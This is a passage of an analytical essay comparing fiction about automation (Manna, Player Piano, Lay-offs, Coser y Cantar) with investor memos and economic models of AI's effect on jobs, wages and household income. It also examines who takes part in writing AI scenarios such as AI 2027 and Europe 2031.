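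He gets out because his father had bought two shares in a robot-run society in Australia. Brain gives one sentence to Australians' decision to join that society, and he describes no political process through which Americans could have avoided Terrafoam or closed it.

### The other side of the river

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) tells a story about automation largely through a manager, Paul Proteus, who runs the industrial works at Ilium, an invented city in New York State. Managers and engineers live across the river from most of the people whose jobs the machines have taken. Anyone without an income can join the army or a public works corps nicknamed the Reeks and Wrecks. Vonnegut had seen automation while working close to the engineers at General Electric, where his job was in public relations.

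In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, the young engineer Paul Proteus helps to record the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape so that lathes can repeat them without him. Hertz is proud to be chosen. Years later they meet in a bar across the river. Hertz is delighted to see Proteus and puts a coin in the player piano, whose keys move up and down with nobody sitting there.

Jacob never meets the consultant who wrote the Manna software. Vonnegut follows a manager, so he can put the man who automated the job in the same room as the man who lost it, and the reader learns who was responsible. Proteus also has choices that Hertz doesn't. When he tires of his position, he can buy an old farm and consider living there. But he only visits the workers' side of the river, and because the novel stays mostly with him, it shows far more of the engineers' parties and rivalries than of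 Hertz's daily life.

Vonnegut's *Player Piano* ends with a revolt in which people smash machines across Ilium. Soon afterwards, a crowd gathers happily around somebody repairing a broken drinks machine. Vonnegut seems to think that people would rebel against having nothing useful to do and then rebuild the machines that had taken their work, because fixing machines is useful work.

### When everyone loses a job at once

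In Ziegelhof, in *Lay-offs* (2025), an employee depends on a machine that belongs to her employer. Lara, a project coordinator at a technology company, has an implant in her neck called a Focus Mate, which labels what she sees, prompts her in interviews, helps her drive and puts technical talk into plain language. It also gives her a small electric shock when she has a thought that doesn't fit the company's culture, even if she never voices it. This is more intrusive than Manna, which could measure how fast Jacob mopped.

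On the day of the lay-offs, a robotic arm pulls out her implant. She also loses her income, health insurance, gym membership and free takeaway meals. She has always used one employer's Focus Mate to line up the next job, so now she has no means of finding another. She is frightened driving home, and buying pasta takes forever without arrows on the floor.

A colleague, Ali, has fought the machine and kept her implant, which she clutches in her bleeding hand. Lara bandages the hand, cooks for her, and brings in another colleague to help make the stolen device work without an employer. This very small-scale solidarity is soon limited because all three want the one device. Lara expects that if Ali got it back and then had to share it, "there'd be blood and it would be mine."

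Friends and relatives can help when they have something to spare. Lara looks at her professional network and sees one person after another announcing that they are available for a new opportunity. In *Manna*, people blacklisted by employers at first live with their parents or sleep on a friend's sofa, but by the time Jacob loses his job, all his relatives are in Terrafoam. Family members can protect each other against job loss only if they don't all need help in the same year. The Larkfield clerk and her husband are safer in this respect than two claims clerks married to each other, although their household income falls by the same amount when she loses her job.

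Ziegelhof also uses what Lara doesn't understand. Elias, whose own body rejected an implant long ago, finally gets this one working. Lara pities him, speaks to him slowly, and thinks how lonely his world must be. The reader can see that he drives well, identifies a bird by its song and is the only calm person in the story. As in *What Maisie Knew*, the viewpoint character supplies the evidence against her own opinion. The ending is hopeful, although nobody in the scene has health insurance. Lara sits on a hill at sunrise with the implant on a rock in front of her, and she may be starting to notice this evidence.

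In Ai Jiang's novelette *I AM AI* (2023), a writer, also named Ai, poses as an AI writing program because that's what customers will pay for. She has a household to support and has to write at a machine's speed, so she replaces parts of her body with machinery to keep up. She still works as a writer, but her customers would say they bought an AI's output, so in displacement statistics her work would look like evidence that software had replaced writers.

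### A factory on the television

Future Tense Fiction's *Coser y Cantar* (2025), by the Mexican writer Gabriela Damián Miravete, begins with workers who have little to lose. The title, literally "to sew and to sing", is a Spanish phrase for something easy. Trix and her cousins Marta and Luisa leave a small Mexican town to sew clothes in an illegal Los Angeles workshop for $3 a garment. Trix goes reluctantly, because her cousins are struggling and ask for her. A colleague cracks a tooth, gets an advance on her wages to pay the dentist, and still can't cover the bill. Debt keeps people in bad jobs here, whereas in *Manna* a lack of savings makes losing the job a catastrophe.

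Then an earthquake brings the factory down, and Marta loses her right hand. A year later survivors hold up signs, one of which compares a $3 shirt with $50,000 of medical treatment. A seamstress paid their piece rate would have to sew about 16,700 garments to earn $50,000.

The women's family in Mexico learns the company's plans from television. The operations manager of AMUSHE, the fashion conglomerate, reads a statement promising to compensate the victims and announcing full automation from next year, so that employees will never be at risk again. Trix's mother shouts at the screen. Trix estimates that 70% of the workforce will lose their jobs, and the union considers the compensation a disguised redundancy. Marta's grandmother thinks they should take the money. Because the company announced the compensation workers had demanded together with the end of their jobs, accepting the money might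 look like agreeing to the job losses.

The union rejects it. With help from a self-governing town named Enea, its members occupy the factory and set up a copy of AMUSHE's online shop to sell recycled clothes for their own cooperative. They cook for one another, and their children do homework among the sewing machines. They can organise partly because they're in the same building. Brian couldn't have started a union at the discount store, because Manna's staggered routes kept him from ever seeing another employee.

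It's also the only one of these stories in which the people affected meet to decide what to do together. The women need the union's permission to tell Enea about its plans, and the members have to agree before anyone occupies anything. Whatever the union decides will have a legitimacy among its members that AMUSHE's televised statement lacks.

### Highway 29

*Warranty Void If Regenerated* (2026) is set in farm country around Marshfield, Wisconsin, where farmers depend on AI-generated software and on people who can fix it. A person with the username Stwerner produced the story with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The work took a couple of months of writing reference documents about the invented world and its style, then about two weeks of cutting fluff and phrases that sounded like AI.

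On the forum Hacker News, a reader who grew up in the area recognized the setting but found errors in it. Highway 29 runs about 15 miles north of Marshfield, not through it. Few people in central Wisconsin grow cabbage, and the metal buildings in an illustration don't look like the ones there. The reader also thought the story misjudged farmers, who are among the heaviest users of data in any industry, and said few family farms of the kind it shows are left.

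Moving the highway would fix the first mistake without changing anything that happens in the story. The complaint about farm size is much more serious, because the plot depends on many independent farmers having their own software and someone nearby to repair it. Another reader expected a single giant farm, with someone on the other side of the world repairing its software. Both readers may be exaggerating, since a family can own a farm and run it on an industrial scale, but this disagreement is about the forecast itself.

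Local detail makes a story easier to check for readers who know the place, while no ordinary reader could check a committee meeting inside OpenBrain. But those readers can check only the present, and the story's main claims are about the future, so the check is mostly useful as indirect evidence. If a human author gets the roads and crops right, that suggests the author spent time there or talked to people who live there, so a reader might trust the author a bit more about the farmers. Accurate details from an AI are weaker evidence of such research, because a model can describe a plausible county road without anyone having visited the county.

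Dates are better than places for checking a prediction. giblfiz (2003), in *robotic doom?*, a forum post from the year *Manna* appeared, quotes its opening with the date May 17, 2010. In another copy of the text, nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers uses Manna or something similar "by 2014 or so". The version on Brain's website keeps May 17 and the town of Cary but gives no year for the opening or for Manna's spread. Confirming that Cary exists doesn't test the forecast, but with the years left in, a reader in 2015 could have seen that the timing was wrong.

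Many readers liked the Wisconsin story and felt cheated when they learned that Stwerner had made it with AI. One had pictured a journalist or novelist exploring a hopeful future, and found the story much less interesting without one. Another complained that there was nobody's worldview to get angry with, and someone replied that a person had prompted the story and posted it. The reply seems right about responsibility, since Stwerner can answer for the premise and the edits, and confirmed the AI's part when a reader asked about inconsistencies. But a reader who took the story as a report of how rural people see AI would be mistaken, just as they would be if a novelist in New York had made it up.

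### What the workers never find out

Jacob does explain why the technology advanced. He describes a university team that links 1,000 video game consoles into a $500,000 machine powerful enough to process vision, and a chip company that later sells a vision module for $8,000. This part of *Manna* reads like an encyclopedia article, and Jacob could have written it without having worked at Burger-G. It also leaves out who paid for the research and whether anyone tried to stop it. Jacob then describes shops, restaurants and building sites replacing their staff with robots, and points out that about half of American workers hold the kind of service job that robots can now do. But he can't explain why nobody prepared for this, and says only that, for some reason, no one seemed to have thought about it.

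In the same chapter, after terrorists who have trained as pilots crash two airliners, the airlines remove all human pilots and turn the cockpits into lounges. Jacob's father is an airline pilot, yet Jacob, oddly, never mentions what happened to his father's job, whether the family kept the house with the swimming pool, or what his father, who had warned him about computers giving orders, said when a computer replaced him. A first-person narrator can slip into an aggregate account as easily as an economist can, and Jacob does so just as the change reaches his own family.

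Jacob covers politics in two paragraphs. He says that the rich control the government, that only candidates they support can get on the ballot, and that cameras and microphones catch anyone who plans a protest. Politics may look this way from a dormitory. But the story shows no official making a decision and no company choosing between two policies, so a reader who wanted to prevent Terrafoam would not learn whom to persuade or when. Jacob mentions Joe Garcia, the founder of Burger-G, only to report that his salary grew from about $20 million to $100 million.

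Ziegelhof never gives a reason for the lay-offs. A machine carries them out, which may lead readers to assume that AI caused them, but the company could equally have lost a big customer or borrowed too much. Lara doesn't know the reason, and neither do many people who lose a job in real life. If a pollster asked her whether AI had taken her job, she could only guess.

In *Coser y Cantar*, the women of a factory cooperative have to vote on an offer without knowing who is paying for it. Police are about to clear the factory when the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights, arrives with a proposal that neither side has seen. The women's home town will buy the machinery and take in the whole cooperative, and the Mexican government has advised Washington not to interfere, to avoid a diplomatic crisis. The women can't work out where the money came from or whether the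 government wants something in return. They learn of this elite bargaining between two governments from a mediator, with the police outside. They get a vote on the proposal, which no one in *AI 2027* gets on the peace treaty, and the story ends while they are still discussing it.

Rivals are also almost absent from the stories. No character wonders what China is doing or whether a competitor is two months behind. If such pressures are why nobody slows down, a reader who knew only these stories would probably blame greed instead.

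### One clerk out of 240,000

One objection to the stories of Jacob, Lara and Marta is that each author invented a likeable person, gave that person bad luck, and left readers to assume that millions will have the same experience. An equally honest writer could describe a clerk who took her eight weeks' pay, found a better job and never missed the old one. Jacob's circumstances are also unusually bad. If his wife had still been working and he had paid off his house, he might have held out for years, and Brain would have had no reason to send him to Terrafoam. Readers would have no good grounds for treating one vivid character as typical, though whether they do is a question for experiments.

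*AI 2027* also follows a single invented company and a single committee, but the objection is weaker there. If only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, a story about one of them covers a far larger share of the cases than a story about one clerk out of 240,000.

In *Workers’ Hands Tell a Story. What If We Listened?* (Future Tense Fiction, 2025), the journalist Alice Driver responds to Damián Miravete's story by drawing on a real industry, meatpacking. Driver has investigated the plants, where years of repetitive work at the pace of machines disable people. They still need human hands, partly because robots struggle to recognise the parts of a carcass and partly because the equipment struggles to withstand harsh daily cleaning chemicals. The example is a useful contrast to the story, because meatpackers so far can't automate everything, as AMUSHE plans to do within a year.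 But Driver also asserts that AI increases exploitation, pollution and overconsumption in fast fashion, and an invented factory can't be evidence for that.

These stories show how something could happen better than they show how often it will. A reader can ask which steps in each story depend on the main character. The fall in wages in *Manna* doesn't depend on Jacob. If he were rude and lazy, he'd still earn the minimum wage for as long as he kept the job, because employers share records and nobody offers more. Research on job loss and on management by software can test whether employers do these things. The rescue in *Coser y Cantar* needs a friendly town with skilled hackers, a sympathetic public, a mysterious buyer and a government willing to put pressure on Washington, and without any one of these the union might well have lost. The story explains fairly well why workers who share a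 building can organise, but it gives little reason to expect them to win.

The reply has limits, because a chain of events can make sense and still contain a false step, and an invented case doesn't show that something has happened even once. Agreement among several authors about a mechanism adds little support, since they may have read the same news or one another's work.

Vonnegut seems to have realised that picking a more typical person wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Player Piano*, officials take a visiting foreign ruler to the home of Edgar Hagstrohm, whom machines have selected as the statistically average American man. The house is full of labour-saving appliances, but one has broken down and Hagstrohm's wife is doing the laundry by hand, which she doesn't mind because it gives her something to do.

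## Households as totals: an investor's memo and economic models

Vonnegut's joke about Edgar Hagstrohm is that even the average man has a particular house with a broken appliance in it. Investors and economists, by contrast, mostly combine millions of households into a few totals. Some of them make family income central to their accounts of the AI transition but describe hardly any individual families.

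### A loop with no brake

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026 in the form of a memo to investors from June 2028, looking back on a crash. The preface calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). The idea for the memo came from Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor who once worked as an analyst at Citadel (eFinancialCareers, *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*).

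On the imagined morning in June, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large companies, is 38% below its peak of October 2026. Citrini explains both with a feedback loop that it says has "no natural brake". AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office staff and their profits rise. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue. Those companies protect their margins by buying more AI, which lets them lay off more staff.

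Citrini argues that companies with falling sales would still spend more on AI, because it lets them cut their total costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The software company ServiceNow charges by the user, so when its clients cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

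Then the loop reaches mortgages. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they signed, often for thirty years. In Citrini's 2028 scenario, the loans were good when they were made, unlike many in 2008. The borrowers had excellent credit and had put down 20%. A careful lender would likewise have found nothing wrong with the mortgage that the couple in the Larkfield example renewed in August on two incomes.

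Such families put off default by emptying their savings, borrowing on credit cards and drawing on their pensions, so the official data look normal for two or three quarters. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle, and banks are lending less, which reduces spending further. Some families also lose money they didn't know was at risk, because life insurers had invested their retirement savings in loans to software companies that AI has since undercut.

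Citrini sums up the damage with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of companies, buildings and machines. It fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and in the memo it drops to 46% over the next four years.

### One product manager, times 300,000

The memo describes one displaced worker, a senior product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year with health insurance. She lost her job in the third round of layoffs, searched for six months, and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Citrini introduces her as a friend and leaves her story after five sentences, explaining that the point is "less the individual story and more the second-order math" and telling readers to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand.

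Citrini doesn't calculate what losses like the product manager's would add up to. She has lost $135,000 a year, or 75% of her pay. If 300,000 people lost the same amount, the total would be $40.5 billion a year, about 0.13% of a $30 trillion economy. That would be a disaster for those households but too small to cause a depression. Her case also doesn't help explain the headline figure of 10.2% unemployment, because she now drives for Uber and statisticians count her as employed. Unemployment was 4.28% when Citrini published, so reaching 10.2% would require roughly 10 million more people to be out of work.

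Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, who take up the "no natural brake" claim, give a formula for the spending that firms lose when one of them replaces a worker:

$$\text{demand lost} = \lambda\,(1-\eta)\,w$$

Here w is the worker's old wage, η is the fraction of it that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on what these firms sell. Driving replaces a quarter of the product manager's pay, so η is 0.25. The two economists use 0.5 as an illustrative value for λ. With these values, each such case costs firms 0.5 × 0.75 × $180,000 = $67,500 a year in sales, and 300,000 cases cost about $20 billion a year.

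The total depends heavily on the person chosen. If she had found another office job at $144,000, firms would have lost $18,000. If a claims clerk on $60,000 took the same 75% pay cut, firms would lose $22,500. Citrini picked a high earner who ended up in a very badly paid job. It focuses on high earners because the top fifth does about 65% of consumer spending, a figure at the upper end of the evidence. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, puts the share between 47% and 65%, depending on the survey, with a central estimate of 59%. The total also depends on how long incomes stay low, since the $40.5 billion annual loss would shrink if most people recovered within eighteen months.

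Most of Citrini's crash therefore has to come from people the multiplication leaves out. Some are existing drivers, whose pay falls as former managers start driving too. Others still have their office jobs but save more because they are frightened. If 50 million worried professionals each spent $2,000 less in a year, firms would lose $100 billion in sales, five times what they lose from the 300,000 displaced workers, even though nobody in those 50 million households would have a job loss to describe.

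### The answer from a trading firm

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, appeared within days of the memo, which had already unsettled share prices. Flight argues that the loop would run too slowly, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, however fast it improves, and the share of people using AI at work every day looked stable. Flight also argues that replacing office workers on this scale would require far more computing power, which would raise its price, and that employers would stop once a task cost more to do with a computer than with a person.

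The brake is real, but on Citrini's figures it would take effect only after a very large price rise. In the memo, an AI agent does the job of a product manager who earned $15,000 a month for $200 a month, so its price would have to rise 75-fold before her employer wanted her back. Flight would presumably treat $200 as implausibly low, since it leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work and fitting the agent into a company.

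Flight's strongest argument is about accounting. Everything an economy produces is bought as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so if output is rising, at least one of these must be rising too. This is a good reply to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It is weaker against the memo's timeline, in which output booms while companies are investing in AI and shrinks from 2027, once consumers have stopped spending. And if the rising item is data-centre construction, the accounts can balance while the product manager is still working as a driver.

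Profits don't vanish either. On the memo's figures, her employer saves $177,600 a year, more than she loses, and that money can go into dividends, lower prices, taxes or new investment. Flight accepts that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but argues that they still spend some of it. Flight concludes that demand would collapse for long only if adoption sped up sharply, AI replaced nearly all labour, computing power grew without limit, new investment was negligible, and governments did nothing.

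*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a partial answer that the analyst Paul Kedrosky sent to a *Financial Times* columnist. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed it at the time. Even if Flight is right that demand won't collapse and that steam power eventually made people richer, a family could still spend its working life in a period when wages stagnated.

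Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas asked why companies would keep replacing workers even if they could foresee the damage to their own sales. An employer that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. If there are ten equal firms, the employer bears only a tenth of that loss. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together, even if every manager understands the problem. In the economists' example, AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and the market has very many firms. Those firms automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. A basic income would help the workers but would not change the incentive to over-automate, while a tax on each automated task could remove it.

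This supports Citrini's claim that firms will automate too much, but not its claim that layoffs will spiral. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, firms choose only once how much to automate, so one round of layoffs can't set off the next. Each further task is also harder to automate than the one before. Firms therefore stop partway unless the saving on a task outweighs both their own share of the lost sales and the difficulty of automating the hardest task. In that case, they replace everyone.

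Chen tried to work out when the feedback loop would run away. The labour share might hold steady if new kinds of human work appear quickly enough, settle at a lower level, or fall to zero through the feedback. Distinguishing these outcomes is useful, but Chen's threshold for the third isn't reliable. In the stability condition printed with the proof, faster automation makes the economy more stable, the opposite of Chen's conclusion. So the dispute between Citrini Research and Citadel Securities is still mostly about whether companies replace people faster than new work appears, and neither side has measured how fast new work appears.

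### An economy made of tasks

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a more careful attempt to connect AI to household income, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). Anthropic makes Claude, the agent that does the product manager's job in Citrini's memo, so a company that would profit from the change employs the people estimating its effect on households. They state that their views aren't necessarily Anthropic's, and they publish every equation so readers can check the work.

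The economists treat the economy as a huge number of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of their work, uses a nurse as an example. AI can't bathe her patient, but it can help her write discharge instructions and may take over charting vital signs completely. Checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients would be a new task for her. They divide workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), and in the model AI affects only their tasks. The other group is everyone else, such as builders, drivers and cleaners.

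A scenario is mainly a set of guesses about how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how often it works alone, and how many new human tasks appear. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so it does 12% of all work. Three quarters of that work is automation rather than assistance, and one new human task appears for every four automated.

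In the model, output rises because work has become cheaper. Employers need fewer cognitive workers. They might keep most of them if wages fell immediately, but wages make only half the adjustment in a year, so some people lose their jobs. They look for work in both groups, but a search outside their own is only about 17% as effective as one within it in normal times, and 4% as effective in the extreme scenario. Demand for the other group grows, because a firm that can design buildings faster needs more builders. The labour share falls because the entire wage for an automated task goes to the owners of capital, however little the automation saved.

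| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive jobs, since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
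| Labour share (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Income of workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Income of capital owners | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

The last two rows multiply the shares by Anthropic's GDP figures. Workers as a group get about $20 trillion a year in every scenario, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. A falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer, since 45% of a much larger economy can equal 60% of a smaller one. But in the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount.

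The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but other economists find the extreme one unlikely. In a survey that ran until February 2026, they expected output and employment to stay near their historical trends until 2030 and gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the working paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

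Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would manage each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. They didn't ask for forecasts of unemployment. The typical respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 but people to use it for only 40% of what it could do, and expected the job search to take eight months. With these answers as inputs, the model gives results near the substantial scenario, with median GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%.

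Those medians come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, fewer than a third of the sample. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time on a suitable task, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half. Only about a fifth gave answers in between, including the median, a saving of about a third.

### Two crashes that look alike

Citrini's memo and the model's extreme scenario give similar figures for workers. The labour share is 46% in the memo and 45% in the scenario, and unemployment is 10.2% and 11.9% respectively. Yet the economy is in a slump in the memo and growing by 15% a year in the scenario, mainly because the model leaves out the feedback from lost wages to lost sales, as its makers acknowledge. The model can't produce Citrini's loop on any settings, so its growth isn't evidence against the loop.

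The memo and the model also differ on what happens to drivers. In the memo, so many former managers take up driving that drivers' pay falls. In the model's extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work ends up a third higher than it would without AI, because the growing economy needs the workers already there and few displaced people join them. The product manager's new job would even count as a raise, because the model assumes that everyone within a group earns the same wage, that the two groups start out equal, and that anyone who switches gets the new group's wage at once. Real displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20% of their pay, according to studies the economists cite, and those who change occupation do worst. Pay for drivers and carers in cities with office layoffs would be a good test of the two accounts, and the result should be clear well before 2030.

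Unemployment is a weaker test, because the same shock can show up as lost jobs or lower pay. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust instantly, only 2.6% of cognitive workers were unemployed, fewer than today, but their wage was 42% lower than without AI. With very sticky wages, 24% were unemployed, and pay was slightly higher for those who kept their jobs.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of the economists, says the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that people have some agency over which one happens. The model leaves out that agency, since it includes no government response, no union and no company that decides to wait. To account for it, a reader has to change an assumption, such as how often AI works alone, and then guess who could bring about that change.

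### A parable with three people in it

*The Big Drift*, a scenario in the summer 2026 issue of *The New Atlantis*, is about institutions rather than totals. It describes what might happen to families, politics and people's sense of purpose if work gradually stops organising their days. It has five phases and three unnamed characters. A graduate in 2027 sends out hundreds of applications, gets no offers and moves back in with her parents. A manager in his mid-forties learns that software will coordinate what is left of his team of twelve. By the late 2030s, a woman in her mid-thirties lives on a basic income that covers the rent, wakes up late and lets an AI assistant fill her hours.

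The graduate is the most useful of the three examples because totals leave her out, as they do whoever would have replaced the Larkfield clerk's retiring colleague. Chen notes that a hiring freeze will probably be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to detect, because the jobs never existed. The Anthropic Institute's model barely represents the graduate, because it adds new workers to the employed and the unemployed in proportion to the size of each group. Even in the extreme scenario, about 88% of new workers go straight into a job.

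The woman on a basic income is less convincing. *The Big Drift* supports her portrayal with trials in Finland and in Boulder, Colorado, where regular payments improved people's well-being without significantly changing how many of them worked. Neither trial showed recipients drifting. The trials also gave money to a few people in places where most others had jobs, so they can't show much about a society where paid work is scarce. Her emptiness is a guess, as was the happiness of the people replaced in *AI 2027*.

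The narrator describes all three people from the outside, reporting that the woman "is not in crisis" but never showing what she thinks about in the afternoon. As a result, the three work more like labels for the phases than like viewpoint characters. The New Atlantis makes the fair complaint that economists' "tools measure output, not meaning", but the three one-paragraph sketches don't measure meaning either.

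### The couple inside the averages

Some facts about households are visible only in economy-wide totals, including whether there is enough money to help them. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, and transferring about 9% of GDP to them each year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up their loss. If AI is less productive and capital is scarce, compensation in the same model would use up 84% of the gains. A displaced clerk would feel much the same in both scenarios, though the right policy would be very different.

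Totals can also show where the money for support would come from. The American government gets most of its revenue by taxing pay, and in Citrini's memo its receipts are 12% below projections just as more people need support. A family waiting for a payment would experience this as a delay, and connecting that delay to the labour share requires totals for the whole economy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) trace the connection through to federal debt in scenarios with job displacement and a higher capital share.

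The model counts workers one at a time, so its averages hide differences between households. The Larkfield clerk is in the model's cognitive group, and her husband, who drives a school bus, is in the other. Suppose each would have earned $50,000 in 2030 without AI, and the extreme scenario happens. If she keeps her job, her pay falls to $44,250 and his rises to $66,800, so together they earn 11% more than they would have, close to the average wage gain of 9.7%. If she is out of work all year, they have only his $66,800, a third less than they would have had. Two claims clerks married to each other lose 11.5% if both stay employed, and more than half if one is out of work all year.

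Anthropic reports that outside reviewers made a similar criticism, noting that the model doesn't follow individual workers and so gives only a coarse picture of the losses from displacement. In the economists' own data, 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside cognitive work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals, but the model uses a single figure for both groups.

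It also leaves out geography. National unemployment of 4.6%, the rate in the substantial scenario, could mean 4.6% everywhere, or 4% in most of the country and 10% in towns with a tenth of the workforce, where a laid-off clerk would be selling her house at the same time as her former colleagues. Citrini handles location better, because an investor in mortgages has to know which cities the bad loans are in. In the memo, late payments rise sharply in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin while the national average still looks normal.

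The rate also doesn't measure how long each person is out of work. A rate of 17.9% among cognitive workers throughout a year could mean that every cognitive worker spent about nine weeks looking for work, or that 17.9% of them were out of work all year while the rest never missed a day. Many families could get through nine weeks on savings and a credit card. If a quarter of the product manager's old salary went to her mortgage, the payments take all of the $45,000 a year she now earns.

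## Who takes part when scenarios are made

Korinek and colleagues had to decide whether to count workers or households before their model could produce any figures, and they chose workers. Everyone who makes a scenario starts with choices like this. Most of the people behind the best-known AI scenarios work in or near AI research and AI policy, so their jobs may influence what they include and leave out. That's hard to prove, because people with similar jobs often also share purposes, such as advising ministers, that could explain the same choices. But the scenario makers have published a good deal about how they worked, and researchers have also asked people outside those fields to write about AI.

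### Four hours, starting in April 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean, who forecasts the production of AI chips, wrote the content of *AI 2027*. They drew partly on tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis as companies, governments or other parties. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen of these exercises informed the scenario, and over 30 have been run. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players.

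Each session opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last moment it can predict with any confidence, and because it expects governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have escalated to a world war.

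This starting point limits which events a session covers and which players can affect them. In April 2027 of the story, the public is still using Agent-1 and hasn't heard of its successor. A session that begins there and stops at superintelligence covers the months when a few people bargain in secret. It leaves out the earlier period, when an insurer might have been trying out its first agents, and probably most of the later one, when large numbers of people would lose their jobs. Someone playing a trade union would have little to do, because the union wouldn't know about the new model and so couldn't strike over it.

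The AI Futures Project lists past participants in its exercise by their real jobs, which include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. It doesn't list the roles they played, so it isn't clear whether anyone played the public, a union or a town. Even if someone played the public, that one player would have been speaking for hundreds of millions of people. If the player was a congressional staffer, the public in the exercise did what a staffer expected it to do. That could be a well-informed guess, since staffers hear from a lot of angry constituents.

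Hundreds of people also reviewed the text, and 79 of them agreed to be named. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who worries about extinction, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the industry's claims. The reviewers held a range of opinions, but their positions in society probably varied much less.

Outsiders can also take part. The team offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The Larkfield clerk is as eligible for these payments as Bengio, but she knows how insurance claims go wrong, and the scenario never mentions insurance claims, so she can't use that knowledge to correct it.

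### The same names on several lists

*Europe 2031* (2026) describes its writers, who include Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, as a small group of AI researchers, think-tankers and investors. Between them they have advised political leaders, helped shape European AI law, co-authored national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands, built advanced models and invested in AI companies. The policy worker and the founder at the centre of the story have careers much like those of its writers.

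The authors acknowledge that they focus almost exclusively on European sovereignty and only touch on other matters, some of them "arguably more pressing". They reason that Europe needs leverage before it can do anything else, including reducing the risks of AI. They did most of the work in their free time and took no money from the AI industry, so a sponsor probably doesn't explain the focus. They also say they deliberately mixed think-tankers, academics, engineers and investors to get a broad range of perspectives. That range covers several professions, but everyone in it deals with AI for a living.

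The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made its own set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. The published list of experts includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as people from the research organisations RAND and Epoch AI and from the Tony Blair Institute, but nobody from a union or a consumer group.

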